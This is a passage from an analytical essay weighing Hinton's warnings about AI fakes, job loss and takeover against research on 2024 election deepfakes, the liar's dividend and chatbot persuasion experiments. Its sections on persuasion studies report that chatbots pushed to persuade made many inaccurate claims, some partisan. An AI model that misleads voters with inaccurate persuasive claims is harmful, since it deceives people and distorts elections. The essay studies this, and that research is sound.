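None of these replies dealt with fakes. Gary Marcus, the critic who went through Hinton's claims most closely, agreed with him about both fakes and jobs. Marcus, a writer and founder of two AI companies, had argued with Hinton about neural networks for thirty years. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, he annotated the broadcast's transcript as if he had been in the room. He denied that chatbots understood what they wrote and listed their errors, such as inventing a vote that made Liz Cheney Speaker of the US House of Representatives. He also complained that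 Pelley never mentioned these failures.

Marcus's best point was about jobs. In the interview, Hinton said that AI was already comparable with radiologists at understanding medical images, but Pelley did not ask about his 2016 forecast. Marcus asked how many radiologists machines had replaced in the seven years since, and answered "Zero." Pelley could have raised the forecast a minute later, when Hinton began to speak of a whole class of unemployed people, because it was Hinton's only forecast about a particular occupation that anyone could yet check.

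Yet Marcus wrote "100% agree" at that passage. He added cybercrime to the list and predicted that automated fake news would be used to manipulate markets and elections. His view of chatbots supports the warning about fakes, because a program that writes fluently but gets facts wrong can still produce propaganda. It fits less well with the warning of mass unemployment, because an employer who cannot trust a system's work has to keep someone to check it, as hospitals did with radiologists. Marcus did not say how he reconciled the two. His examples came from the chatbots of 2023, and whether the job warning proves right depends on how quickly such errors disappear.

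### The charge of distraction

The sharpest criticism came from people who studied the harms AI was already doing. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, was angry that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade at the company, especially about Timnit Gebru, whose job there ended in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Google later forced Mitchell out too. She listed discrimination, hate speech and "nonconsensual pornography of women" as present harms and said of Hinton, "He's skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off."

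Others made the same complaint in the days after he left. The Daily Dot quoted a Twitter user who wrote that Hinton's concerns were "the very same" as those for which Google had pushed out Gebru and her team. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*, Sarah Myers West of the nonprofit AI Now Institute asked "whose needs are being put front and center". In June the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* cites that line and argues against it.

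Mitchell's list also shows a gap in Hinton's warning about fakes. Hinton worried that viewers would believe false things or stop believing true ones, but pornographic fakes harm the woman they depict even when every viewer knows they are fake, so the public's ability to spot fakes would not protect her.

On 2 May, when CNN asked whether he wished he had stood behind Gebru and other whistle-blowers, Hinton said that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, and that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of AI taking over. He was milder on PBS three days later, saying that the present harms mattered too. The two answers are consistent, since he could think an AI takeover more serious and still care about present harms. But the first sounded dismissive and did not address Mitchell's complaint about his silence. Hinton was a vice president with a Turing Award,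 so speaking up for Gebru in 2020 would probably have been far less risky for him than it was for her colleagues.

Researchers have since partly tested whether talk of AI takeover draws attention away from other harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the critics' argument in steps. Critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not yet exist, and that it therefore distracts from present harm.

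They find little evidence for any of the steps. The success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they played risks down. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems, including deepfakes, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered disinformation and job displacement.

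Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. Its finding that concern about present harms did not fall is also inconclusive, because attention to nearly every AI topic rose after ChatGPT, and this concern might have risen further without the talk of extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made that comparison, at least for individuals, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments,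 they also rated how likely and how serious those harms would be.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read. Misinformation and job losses were among the harms that worried them most. One result that supported the critics came from the second experiment, where people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which was larger, they rated the impact slightly higher, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

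This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that frightening people about extinction makes them stop caring about fakes and jobs. But survey respondents can rate every risk as serious, whereas the critics were mainly worried about newspaper space and legislative time, which are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the effect on funding, regulation and the political agenda as an open question.

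Space was limited even in Hinton's own interviews. On PBS, he gave fakes and job loss a few sentences each and talked about AI takeover for nearly all the rest. His talk on 3 May at a conference run by *MIT Technology Review* was almost entirely about takeover. He was right that other people were already discussing the other risks, but few of them could get a long interview on national television, and he spent most of his on takeover. In that limited sense he did distract from his own warnings about fakes and job loss, though he might not have been invited at all if he had spoken only about those.

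He may also have picked the subject least likely to rouse the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people, in which risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and extinction came last in every demographic group. The test took place more than two years after Hinton's interviews, and opinion may have shifted. Hinton was also trying to reach a different audience. He told Bennett he had gone public to bring more money and more creative scientists into the work of keeping AI under control, and scientists may well find takeover a more interesting research problem than unemployment.

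## 2024: what AI fakes did in a year of elections

As many as two billion people were due to vote in 2024, in India, Indonesia, Mexico, Britain, the European Union, the United States and dozens of other places. Hinton had put no date on his warning about fakes. These elections were its first real test because they had set dates, rivals with a motive to deceive, and researchers looking for forgeries.

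In *Misinformation reloaded* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier had already listed Hinton's worry that people would "not be able to know what is true anymore", which they quoted from the *New York Times*, among fears about AI that they considered overblown.

### Why they expected little

Simon, Altay and Mercier respond to three separate fears. The first is that AI will increase the supply of falsehoods because it makes them nearly free to produce. They reply that the internet already holds far more falsehood than anyone reads. A small group of people, typically strong partisans or those who distrust institutions, consume most of it. They go looking for it and can already find all they want. People's attention doesn't grow with the supply, so extra false articles would mostly compete for the same readers.

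Forgers have had Photoshop for decades and often do not bother with it, because a crude picture that supports the right story is good enough. This weakens another fear, that AI will do harm by improving the quality of fakes. Most people also get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would rarely see the better fakes, and AI can help honest journalists too. The three researchers cited a calculation that Altay and Mercier had published with Alberto Acerbi in 2022, which estimated that the appeal of false content would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before AI tipped the balance towards falsehood. For example, if a reader sees two false items for every 98 reliable ones and AI makes the reliable items 1% more attractive, the reader takes in about one more of them. The false items would have to become about 49% more attractive to gain as much.

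The last fear is targeted persuasion. A chatbot can write a different message for every voter, but a campaign still needs data about each voter and has to pay to get the right message to them. Earlier studies of targeted political advertising found small effects that varied with the context.

This argument's weak point is that it concerns averages. One forged recording on the last day of a close campaign could matter even if false items stayed at 2% of everything people read, and an honest article does not cancel a false one that people remember better. Simon, Altay and Mercier also relied mostly on evidence from rich democracies with strong news media, and they said AI might do more harm elsewhere.

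### What researchers counted

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They asked whether the maker of each one meant to deceive. If so, they estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor.

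In 39 of the 78 cases they saw no intent to deceive. Some of these were parodies, and some were chatbots' wrong answers to honest questions. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice typed messages for a clone of it to read aloud, and told voters he was doing so. Venezuelan journalists used AI-made presenters to avoid government reprisals. Of the other 39, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Making each of these 39 without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

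Fakes made without AI were also more common. The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, found that in the US campaign, fakes made by ordinary editing or relabelling were seven times as common as AI-generated ones. In India, someone used simple cuts to remove the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that AI has not fundamentally changed political misinformation. The cost estimate supports this for parties and governments, which can easily afford a few hundred dollars. The argument is much less convincing for a bored teenager, who wouldn't hire a voice actor but might spend a dollar on a cloned voice. There is some evidence that such people mattered. A team at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, studied the UK election of July 2024 and found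 that members of the public had made most of the misleading AI content that went viral. Many claimed to be joking or trolling, as the team explained in The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024).

The same team had already looked at 112 national elections held since January 2023 and found signs of AI interference in only 19, according to TechInformed. It then counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK campaign, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. It found far more in the US presidential race, though it called the volume moderate. *Lessons Learned*, by the team's lead researcher (Stockwell, 2025), reported no evidence of a measurable effect on the American result.

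Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024) describes how the researchers also traced the spread of three of the best-known American fakes. A parody video of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, peaked after Elon Musk reshared it. The ten accounts that spread it most all belonged to prominent people with right-leaning views, and none looked like a bot. Another video showed a Secret Service agent smiling during the assassination attempt on Donald Trump. Of the ten accounts that spread it most, three were news organisations and one was a fact-checker, and all four were reporting that it was fake. So even the most successful fakes relied on famous people and the press for their audience, much as Simon, Altay and Mercier had argued.

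Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published the most quoted figure. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the major elections. Meta had an obvious interest in a low number. The figure compares AI content on political and social topics with fact-checked falsehoods of every kind, so AI's share of the political ones may have been higher than 1%. It is also based on fact-checkers' ratings, so a fake that one person saw counts the same as a fake that a million people saw.

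Other people's counts were similarly low, though. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, gathered several, including a study of Indian WhatsApp messages, an estimate from Bangladesh and the records of Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation.

| Who counted | What they counted | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Fact-checked misinformation on its platforms, major elections | Under 1% |
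| Logically Facts | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| Researchers in India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Researchers in Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers reviewed | 1.9% |
| News Literacy Project | Known false claims about the US election | About 6% |

The Indian study is probably the strongest of these. Its researchers started with messages that had spread widely, rather than with claims somebody already suspected, as fact-checkers do. They also looked inside a private messaging service, which hardly anyone else managed.

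Foreign governments used AI, but without much success. In Taiwan, a China-based operation circulated deepfake videos about a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. *AI-pocalypse Now* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) reports that Microsoft called it the first confirmed case of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election, and that people exposed it quickly. A Russian-linked network that targeted Britain had chatbots rewrite real news stories with a pro-Russian slant, and often left its instructions in the published text. *Cheap Tricks*, by the research company Graphika, describes the same sloppiness elsewhere, including poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and profile pictures that still carried the AI tool's watermark.

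### The Slovak recording

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio clip appeared on the messaging service Telegram. Played over still photographs, it sounded like Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, telling the journalist Monika Tódová how he had bought votes in Roma villages. The conversation never took place. The International Press Institute's *Fake Voices of Europe* describes the clip and quotes Tódová as saying, "It sounded like my voice."

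The clip came out in the 48 hours before the vote, when Slovak politicians and media outlets are supposed to stay silent, which made it hard to refute widely. Meta's rules at the time banned faked video of people saying things they had never said but did not cover faked audio. Vumetric's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* (2023) cites *WIRED* for both points. Šimečka and Tódová's newspaper immediately denied that the recording was real, and the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. By AFP's count, more than 100,000 people had seen it on Facebook and at least 30,000 on Instagram, as reported in The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*. Others received it by chain email, with a transcript. Nobody has established who made it, and the International Press Institute considers that almost impossible because the clip first spread on Telegram.

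Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Some newspapers asked whether this was the first election a deepfake had swung, mainly because Šimečka had seemed to be ahead, including in the exit polls. But people answer exit polls after they have voted, so a recording they heard beforehand cannot explain why those polls were wrong. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, suggest that Fico's supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. They also point to years of pro-Russian propaganda, and to pre-election surveys in which only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government and more than half believed stories about election rigging.

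The clip is unlikely to have decided which party came first. Fico's party beat Šimečka's by about five percentage points, or some 147,000 votes. To produce that margin, the clip would have had to move over 73,000 people from Šimečka's party to Fico's, more than half the people AFP could count as having seen it. But a smaller effect could still have mattered, because Fico needed the ten seats of the Slovak National Party for his majority, and that party cleared the 5% threshold for entering parliament by fewer than 20,000 votes. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, an early paper on the case, argues that the clip brought disenchanted voters out for Fico, but describes its analysis as speculative. No study has measured whether the clip had this effect.

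De Nadal and Jančárik point out that prominent Slovak politicians shared the recording, a fact missing from the argument about vote-swinging. People may shrug off a forgery from an anonymous account, but a politician they trust can give it both an audience and some credibility.

### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received a phone call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to skip the primary. A New Orleans street magician had made the recording with AI in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who hired him, later said he had wanted to warn people about AI.

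The recording was the sort of fake Hinton had described, a convincing voice that almost anyone could make. It had little visible effect. Biden's name was not on the ballot, but he won easily on write-in votes. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone services, fined Kramer $6 million. New Hampshire also charged him with felonies, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

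Kapoor and Narayanan point out that Kramer could have hired an impersonator, since the call was a fixed recording, and that the law already covered it. To be fooled, a voter also had to believe that the president was calling to discourage voting. PolitiFact adds that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. A heavy fine within the year may have helped deter others, in which case the episode is as much evidence about enforcement as about the weakness of fakes. Regulators could fine Kramer because they could find him, whereas Slovak police were preparing to investigate the recording in their country for a third time when CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia* described the case.

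### Romania's annulled election

Romania was the only country where a court annulled a national vote in 2024 because of online manipulation, and people often list it among the elections that AI disrupted. On 24 November Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent with single-digit support in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23%. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis published declassified intelligence notes about the campaign. Two days later, shortly before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

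The notes described a campaign on the video app TikTok. About 25,000 accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and influencers received money to promote Georgescu, often without telling their viewers that the posts were political advertising. Georgescu had declared that he spent nothing. The notes suggested that Russia was involved but gave the public no proof that it had run the campaign.

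The court's ruling mentions the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign, alongside undeclared funding, but the court did not base its decision on a deepfake. The notes focus on coordinated accounts and paid influencers, which are older methods than generative AI. TikTok's recommendation system, which showed the posts to viewers, is AI in a broad sense, but it did not fabricate anything, and Hinton's warning was about fabrication. The Romanian case is evidence that organised promotion can lift a little-known candidate, but it is weak evidence about fakes.

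Hinton said in Stockholm that same month that fake videos were already corrupting elections. None of the three best-known cases supports his claim, at least if corrupting an election means changing who wins.

### What the counts miss

Almost all the evidence from 2024 concerns fakes that somebody noticed, so databases leave out any forgery good enough to fool fact-checkers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the low number of known cases could mean many are missing, although a separate German Marshall Fund list covering a slightly longer period has only 133 entries. Private messages are an even larger gap in the evidence. De Nadal and Jančárik note that propagandists increasingly use WhatsApp and Telegram, where outsiders cannot see what circulates. Stockwell asked for laws that would give researchers access to the platforms' data.

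The counts also measure how many fakes there were, not what people believed. Simon and Altay reply that if fakes had swayed voters en masse, the effect would have shown up somewhere, such as in a gap between polls and results. That is reasonable for large effects. But Harris would have won the presidency with Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, where Trump's margins added up to about 230,000 votes out of some 16 million. Half that number switching sides, well under one voter in a hundred, would have been enough to reverse the outcome, and no poll can detect a shift that small. Nobody has shown that fakes caused such a shift. Simon and Altay say only that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects and leaves room for subtler ones.

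Asking voters doesn't settle whether deepfakes changed their votes. In one survey that the Turing researchers cite, 48% of Americans said political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. That is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, since it would make a rare kind of content one of the strongest forces in the election. People are poor judges of what influenced them, and some may have been thinking of fakes that made them angrier at a candidate they already opposed. The researchers suspected that fakes mostly hardened existing opinions, including discriminatory views of women.

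Fakes can harm the people they depict even if they don't change any votes. In Britain, the Turing team saw online harassment rise against candidates shown in fakes, and worried that this would discourage others from standing.

Fakes could also increase general distrust, even if no particular fake succeeds. The Turing team saw British audiences unsure whether genuine-looking content was authentic. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe, people who had seen deepfakes rated all kinds of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them the content was fake. But Simon and Altay find little sign so far that such doubt has become widespread, and they expect many people to respond by relying more on sources they already trust.

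Warnings about AI fakes can feed the same distrust as the fakes. Alexander Babuta, who directs the Turing Institute's security centre, said that the fear of election interference can be as damaging as the content itself. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote in 2023 that excessive alarm might reduce trust in accurate news. If they are right, Hinton's remark that nobody knows what is true any more may have added slightly to that distrust.

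### The liar's dividend

In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the phrase "liar's dividend" for the advantage dishonest people gain when the public knows that recordings can be faked. For example, a politician caught on a real recording can claim it is fake.

In August 2024 Trump claimed that the Harris campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at a Detroit airport, although thousands of people, including reporters, had been there. In July, when Biden announced on television that he was leaving the race, some people insisted that the broadcast was fake and cited the colour of his skin as proof. The second case comes from the same doubt about whether footage is real, though it is not strictly a liar's dividend because nobody was escaping blame.

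The best evidence that politicians can regain support by calling a true story fake comes from five survey experiments that Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about real political scandals and then saw different responses from the politician involved. Support recovered more when the politician falsely called the story misinformation than when the politician apologised or stayed silent. The false claim worked against written reports of a scandal but largely failed against video.

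Simon and Altay doubt that AI adds much, because politicians have always denied true stories with whatever excuse was available. By 2017, Trump had questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which he boasted about groping women, years before anyone could generate such a recording from a typed request. Whether people accept a denial depends mostly on whether they already trust the person making it. Simon and Altay know of no systematic research showing that the excuse "it's just AI" has changed a major political story.

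That may be right about 2024 but wrong about later years. Video probably resisted denial in the experiments because people thought it was hard to fake. If that belief weakens, the excuse that worked against written reports could begin to work against recordings too, even if fakes get no better than those the public has already heard about.

The same doubt also protects people from fakes. Tódová thought the Slovak recording ridiculous when she first heard it, but people unfamiliar with the case needed some reason to believe Šimečka's denial, and knowing that AI can clone a voice is a good one. So campaigns that teach the public to suspect recordings reduce one of the harms Hinton described, belief in false things, but may increase the other, disbelief in true ones.

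### Which part of the warning the year tested

Hinton's warning began with a flood of false photos, videos and text. Fact-checkers, platforms and researchers saw no such flood in politics in 2024, so Simon, Altay and Mercier forecast that part better. Hinton's later claim about corrupted elections also did badly, though the evidence can rule out only large effects. The year barely tested his claim that the average person would lose track of what is true. Testing that would require repeated surveys of what people believe and which genuine recordings they reject, because a count of forgeries measures neither.

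The 2024 elections also tested only that year's tools and habits. Stockwell's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025) described fakes in the 2025 elections that were more sophisticated and harder to debunk, as well as attempts to change results by keeping voters at home. Most American states with laws on political deepfakes only require campaigns to disclose that they used AI, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Such a rule would have done nothing about an anonymous recording like the Slovak one.

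## 2025 and 2026: persuasive chatbots, better fakes and proof of origin

In Stockholm in December 2024, Hinton pointed to fake videos as a way for AI to corrupt elections. In June 2025 he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that another very effective method was to fit political messages to each voter's personal data. Anyone who wanted to do this, he said, would try to collect as much data as possible about the whole electorate. According to The Singju Post's transcript, it worried him to see Elon Musk, who had been leading a cost-cutting drive in the US government, insist on access to databases that officials had carefully kept apart. Someone who knew a voter's income and other details could have an AI write messages that the voter would find "very convincing, telling them not to vote, for example". Hinton admitted that he had "no reason other than common sense" to suspect Musk of this.

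Targeted persuasion can use true messages that a campaign sends under its own name, so the low counts of deepfakes in 2024 don't measure it.

Hinton also complained that the feeds on YouTube and Facebook show people whatever makes them indignant, because indignant people click and clicks sell advertisements. "We don't have a shared reality anymore," he told Bartlett. He said he shared a reality with people who watch the BBC or read the *New York Times*, but almost none with people who watch Fox News. This is a poor example, because editors choose the stories at all of those outlets, and their audiences had drifted apart without algorithms. The news feed on his own phone was a better example. Three quarters of its stories were about AI, and he could not tell whether the whole world was talking about AI or his feed only made it seem so.

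Hinton's complaint about feeds mostly concerns how platforms make money, and the systems that choose the stories are older than chatbots. His claim about targeted persuasion is newer and easier to test, and several research teams have tested it.

### GPT-4 with personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to what Hinton described. The researchers recruited 900 people online, and each spent about ten minutes debating a set proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

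GPT-4 with the six facts was the most persuasive opponent. Participants who debated it had 81% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's side than those who debated a human without the facts. Leaving out ties, it was more persuasive than that human opponent 64.4% of the time. The difference was about a third of a point on the five-point scale. Human opponents did no better with the facts than without them.

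This comparison changes both the debater and the data, so it can't show whether the personal data helped. For that we have to compare GPT-4 with and without the data. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a significant difference there too, but they had made a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, put the gain from the data at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% loss to a 128% gain, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all.

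The effect was also weakest on strongly held opinions, where it would matter most in an election. On the ten topics people felt most strongly about, GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was no longer statistically significant, even when it had the personal data.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation lasted nine minutes.

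Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data. They told the model what the person already thought and why, in the person's own words. They trained models on past conversations and nine facts about each participant, such as age and party. They also trained a second model, called a reward model, which used all this information to pick the reply most likely to change that person's mind. Personal data added an average of 0.43 points out of 100, and none of the methods added more than one point.

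Other changes had far larger effects. Opinions moved by 8.3 points when the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 when they told them to concentrate on facts and evidence. A newer version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than an older version of about the same size, apparently because OpenAI had trained it differently after the initial stage of learning from text. Using a reward model also raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A company's safeguards on its best chatbot therefore would not stop a determined campaign with a modest budget.

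The more persuasive models were less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. But when they told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

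The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since a model the researchers told to make facts up was no more persuasive than before. The number of checkable claims, true or false, predicted how persuasive a model was. A model pushed to produce many claims quickly probably runs short of true ones. Hinton warned of a bad actor with a forged video, but a campaign could instruct a chatbot to stick to the evidence and still spread large amounts of misinformation unintentionally.

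Some of the same researchers then matched chatbots against skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second study, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

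| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

The chatbots won because they wrote more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed, it made about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Whether participants felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

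### Why the results on personal data differ

Other studies of persuasion using personal data also conflict. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, an early set of seven small studies, found that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's personality or politics could change their attitudes. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The research summary in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) lists results on both sides.

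Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies compare. An AI with personal data easily beats an average person but barely beats an AI with a good generic instruction. Personalisation also looks more effective when compared with a message meant for somebody else. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested this in two experiments with about 650 people each. Participants read six short fundraising posts and divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Some posts suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some suited the opposite kind of reader. Well-matched posts brought a gain in one experiment, while the notable result in the other was a penalty for badly matched posts. A campaign with poor data could therefore do worse than one with no data.

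The length of the message probably matters too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate. In such a short message, it may help to know which argument will suit a retired woman who votes Republican. A chatbot that makes 25 or 37 claims has less need to know this, since one of them is likely to appeal to almost anybody. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why making many claims works. People also reveal a good deal about themselves while they argue, so a chatbot in a long conversation collects some personal data without any database.

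Finally, the samples differ in size. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in which GPT-4 had the personal data and 150 in which it did not, too few to tell a small gain from a large one or from none. With nearly 77,000 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues could detect a gain of less than half a point. Both studies are compatible with a small positive effect, which is the best estimate available for conversations about politics.

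Hinton was thus right that AI could become very persuasive but probably wrong about the reason, at least as far as the wording of messages goes. Personal data can also help a campaign decide whom to contact. Suppose a campaign sends messages that discourage voting to 200,000 people, half of them its own supporters, and 1% of the recipients stay at home. Each side loses 1,000 votes. If the campaign knows who supports whom, it can send all 200,000 messages to the other side's supporters and gain a net 2,000 votes, even if every message is the same. These experiments cannot show this advantage because researchers assign people to messages at random. American campaigns already hold much of the data they would need, since many states let them see who has registered with which party, and this weakens Hinton's point about the government databases.

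### From opinions to votes

In an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change support for real candidates. In late summer 2024, more than 2,300 Americans each chatted for about six minutes with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025) in the same issue. Most of the change came from people who opposed the AI's candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards Trump, while people who talked to a chatbot on their own side hardly moved.

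Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* describes similar experiments that Lin and colleagues ran around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, randomly assigning people to a chatbot arguing for one of the two main candidates. In Massachusetts they tested a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs and found shifts of more than ten points, presumably because few voters had firm opinions on it. They had told the chatbots to stay factual, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims in every country.

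Vargiu and Nai compare these effects with political advertising, which on a realistic estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. But the chatbot effects are shifts on a scale of support, and a Harris voter who moves from 10 to 14 in support for Trump still votes for Harris. The chatbots in this study also tailored their arguments to each participant's stated preferences, so the results don't show how much the tailoring added.

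The effect also fades. In Lin's study, about a third of it remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. A campaign could time its conversations for the last week before a vote, when fading would matter less.

Getting people to have the conversations is a bigger obstacle. Participants were paid, and those in Lin's study knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Few voters will choose to argue about tax policy with a campaign's chatbot for nine minutes. If one voter in 20 did so and moved by three points, the average shift across the electorate would be 0.15 points.

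Campaigns are nonetheless using chatbots to talk to voters. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that a chatbot may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign does not stand behind. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If a company or government shaped how those chatbots discuss a candidate, it could reach these users without having to recruit them. This seems a more serious version of Hinton's worry than a campaign with a database, because people would be using the chatbot for some other purpose.

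Hinton's example, a message that persuades someone not to vote, concerns actions rather than opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied actions by having an AI urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the AI that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures. The instruction to give many facts, which had worked best on opinions, worked worst on signing. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the cause.

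The research on opinions is therefore a poor guide to turnout. Nobody in these experiments tried to talk people out of an action they had planned, and discouraging a voter may not be as easy as encouraging a sympathiser to sign a petition.

### Fakes in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 had far more AI material than the 2024 campaign, at least in paid advertising. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. It called its 2026 figure almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect. People's Daily's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites these numbers alongside the claim that AI disinformation is flooding voters' feeds.

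The numbers support a narrower claim because they measure spending on advertisements with a named sponsor. The average was more than $600,000 an advertisement, and most of that presumably paid for airtime, not for making the videos. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that most of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. A voter who sees a candidate do something absurd in an opponent's advertisement has a good reason to doubt it, but some viewers will miss the sponsor's name, and others will see a clip posted without it.

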